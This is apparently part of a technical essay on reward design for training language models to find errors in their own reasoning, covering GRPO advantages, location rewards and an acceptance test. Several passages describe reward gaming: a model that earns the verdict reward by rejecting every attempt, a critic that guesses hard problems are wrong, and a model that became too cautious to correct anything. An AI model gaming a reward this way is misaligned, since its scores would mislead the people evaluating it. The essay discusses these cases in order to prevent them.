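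The experiments on access decisions support including the penalty. When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated their training in a second implementation, a reward for recall alone lowered the model's true score by 0.122, compared with 0.083 for the sufficiency reward under the same conditions. With the recall reward, the model also cited almost three more features per explanation. The researchers recommend adding a precision term to any reward of this kind.

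### Why the answer and the diagnosis need separate rewards

Adding the final-answer reward to a diagnosis reward can still give an accurate diagnosis and a false one the same score. With the penalised location match, the totals are 2 for A, 1.25 for E, 1 for B, C and D, and 0 for F. D's accurate diagnosis and C's false one therefore both receive an advantage of about −0.07.

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe this as a general problem with using GRPO on a sum of rewards. They propose normalising each reward separately within the group and then adding the resulting advantages. In their experiments on tool use, mathematics and code, this worked better than normalising the sum.

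Normalising the rewards separately would not give D a positive total advantage. D gets −1.41 for its answer and +1.39 for its diagnosis, which add up to about −0.03. C gets +0.71 and −0.83, or about −0.12. If the group contained only B, C and D, the answer rewards would be 1, 1 and 0 and the location rewards 0, 0 and 1, so with equal weights the advantages would sum to zero for all three responses. Liu and colleagues cite this pattern as one where their method gives non-zero advantages, but that is true of each reward alone, not of the equally weighted sum.

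The cancellation happens because every token receives the sum. If the diagnosis reward goes only to the diagnosis and the answer reward only to the rest of the response, D's diagnosis gets +1.39 and its faulty subtraction gets −1.41. C's false diagnosis gets −0.83 and its correct new solution gets +0.71.

Xu and colleagues applied the critique reward only to the critiques, but applied the answer reward to every token, because a critique can influence the reasoning that follows. They also scaled up the critique reward because critiques make up a small share of the text. In the later part of training, they alternated between 40 steps rewarding answers and 40 steps rewarding critiques to reduce conflict between the two goals.

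Some of the answer reward could reasonably reach the diagnosis, because accurate diagnoses should lead to more right answers over many groups. But a single answer is a noisy measure of whether a diagnosis was useful, as D's slip shows. Averaging over several revisions by a separate reviser is more reliable.

A judge that gives only one score can still mix the two goals. Wang and colleagues' rubric puts a reflection that "identifies an error but fails to fix it" in the 3–5 band, along with vague remarks that something is wrong. D could therefore score no higher than one of those vague remarks. To prevent this, the judge should see the diagnosis without the new answer and score only how accurate the diagnosis is.

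Liu and colleagues also discuss giving an easier reward only when a harder one reaches a threshold. Rewarding a diagnosis only when the answer is right would give D nothing. Rewarding the location only when the verdict is right is safer, because a response that accepts the flawed work can't also have found the error.

### Why the training set needs correct work

All six responses concern a flawed attempt. If every attempt in training were flawed, a model could earn the full verdict reward by rejecting everything. If the fourth line instead correctly read 192 ≡ 3, a response that rejected the attempt would be wrong, even if it went on to answer 3. With equal numbers of flawed and correct attempts, rejecting everything earns an average verdict reward of 0.5.

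Taking the right and wrong solutions from the same problems also helps. For RefCritic, Tang and colleagues sampled eight solutions per problem, dropped problems where all eight were right or all were wrong, and kept at most one right and one wrong solution to each of the rest. A critic trained on such pairs can't do well by guessing that solutions to hard problems are wrong.

The scoring must then reward accepting correct work. *DeepCritic* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this with a simple location reward. The critic receives 1 if it names the first wrong step of a flawed solution or outputs −1 for a correct solution, and 0 otherwise. This format also deals with E. The critic reports the first step it rejects, so a critic that rejects every step would name the substitution and receive 0.

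A right final answer doesn't guarantee that the work is correct. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* identifies two traces that reach the right answer without a valid argument, where the models had essentially been lucky. If such work were labelled "correct", a model would be penalised for finding a real error in it. Yang and colleagues reduce this risk by automatically labelling a solution correct only if, from every intermediate step, more than half of the sampled continuations reach the right answer. An error that the model usually recovers from could still pass.

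Correct examples can also make a model too cautious. When Kumar and colleagues added them to their paired fine-tuning data, the model stopped correcting anything. The training set therefore needs enough flawed work, and enough reward for finding its errors, that a model which accepts everything also scores poorly.

### Choosing a reward

The choice depends mainly on what evidence of correctness is available:

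| Reward | What it needs | What it checks in the diagnosis | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Known answers or software tests | Nothing | Mathematics and code, for training the answer |
| Progress bonus | The same, for two attempts | Nothing | Mathematics and code, for training the second answer |
| Verdict only | Known answers or tests, with right and wrong attempts | Verdict | Mathematics and code, as a cheap first stage |
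| Location match | Step labels or inserted errors | Verdict and location | Mathematics with clear steps, and agent tasks with labelled actions |
| Checked critique | Experts to train and audit a checker, which then reads every critique | Verdict, and whether the named errors are real | Proofs |
| Repair over baseline | Known answers or tests, and many extra revisions | Whether the diagnosis helps | Code with strong tests, and hard mathematics |

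For mathematics with step labels, the penalised location match is a good starting point, and the labels may not need to come from humans. Yang and colleagues first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter critic, which had an average F1 of 54.1 on six test sets, four of them from ProcessBench. Reinforcement learning raised this to 63.5 with 14,200 automatically labelled solutions and to 67.1 with 40,700 human-labelled ones. The automatic labels produced nearly three-quarters of the gain from human labels, although the difference in quantity makes it hard to compare their quality.

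Their automatic rule labels a step as the first error only if all continuations from that step and every later step fail, and more than half of those from each earlier step succeed. If the model recovers from "192 ≡ 1" in even two of ten continuations, the rule labels no error and discards the attempt. This avoids many false labels but also removes mistakes the model can sometimes fix.

Training with the location reward also made the critic's feedback more useful for repair. On 500 competition-style problems, a 72-billion-parameter model improved from 77.0% to 82.0% after revising its work with feedback from the 7-billion-parameter critic. With feedback from the critic's untrained base model, it fell to 76.2%. Yang and colleagues did not subtract the success rate of a retry without a critique, so part of the gain may come from better verdicts that prompted the model to try again.

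Without step labels, a repair reward is the natural choice, but it takes a lot of compute. RefCritic sampled 64 revisions for each of 128 solutions per training step, which is 8,192 revisions per step and about 2.5 million over the 300 steps that used the repair reward. A critic trained this way on mathematics may also need further training for other subjects. The stronger RefCritic model raised accuracy on programming problems from 51.0% to 54.1%, but the same model without this training reached 52.4% as a critic. On graduate-level science questions, RefCritic raised accuracy only from 58.7% to 59.3%.

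Proofs often have no final answer to check, so the checked critique suits them best. It requires experts to score enough proofs and critiques first, as they did for Shao and colleagues.

In agent tasks, an early mistake changes everything the agent sees afterwards, so labelling steps takes more work. In *MiRL* (2026), one model checks each action as the agent proposes it. If the action is likely to cause failure, a teacher model writes a replacement and the task continues from there. Later errors are then less likely to be consequences of the first. The method needs a reliable checker, a capable teacher and a task that can run step by step. It discards an attempt if the teacher can't write an acceptable replacement within three tries.

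A cheaper option is to train the agent on examples of error analysis, then have it label its own attempts. *SCOPE* (2026) reports that this training made agents with 3 and 7 billion parameters substantially better at locating errors. On one measure, the trained 3-billion-parameter model beat the untrained 7-billion-parameter one. Self-labelling is still far from precise. In household tasks, the largest penalty from Zhu and colleagues' diagnoses fell within one step of the error judged decisive in only 34.1% of failed attempts.

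### An acceptance test

To show that a diagnosis reward worked, compare the trained model with its earlier version and with a copy trained for the same amount of compute on final answers only. Each model should attempt new problems and diagnose its own work. People then label the mistakes without knowing which model made them. The trained model passes if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It detects more of its flawed attempts than either comparison model, without rejecting more correct ones. This holds both immediately after it writes the attempt and in a fresh conversation.
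2. It gives the right location and cause for a larger share of its flawed attempts, without naming more false errors per diagnosis.
3. Correcting the step it names raises the success rate more than correcting a random step.
4. Its diagnoses help a separate reviser more than a bare statement that the attempt is wrong, and more than diagnoses written for other attempts.
5. Its first answers are about as accurate as those of the copy trained on final answers, within a margin set before the test.
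6. The improvement extends to kinds of error that were rare in training, such as bad plans if the training data contained mostly slips in arithmetic.

A screen that takes less work can come before the third condition. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a test on 800 failed answers, in which a model continued from just before and just after the step a critic flagged. Including the flagged step cut the success rate from 13.3% to 6.9%, while including a random step made no difference. The screen needs no corrected step but, like sampled step labels, it can count a true step as a mistake if that step leads to a hard calculation. A model that passes the screen still needs the full test.

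The second condition needs a fairly large sample. With 400 flawed attempts from each model and rates near 50%, the difference between two models has a 95% margin of error of about 7 points. The trained model's remaining mistakes may be harder to diagnose than the ones it no longer makes, so all three models should also diagnose a shared set of attempts. If the trained model improves only on the shared set, it may have become better at criticising other models' work but not at diagnosing its own.
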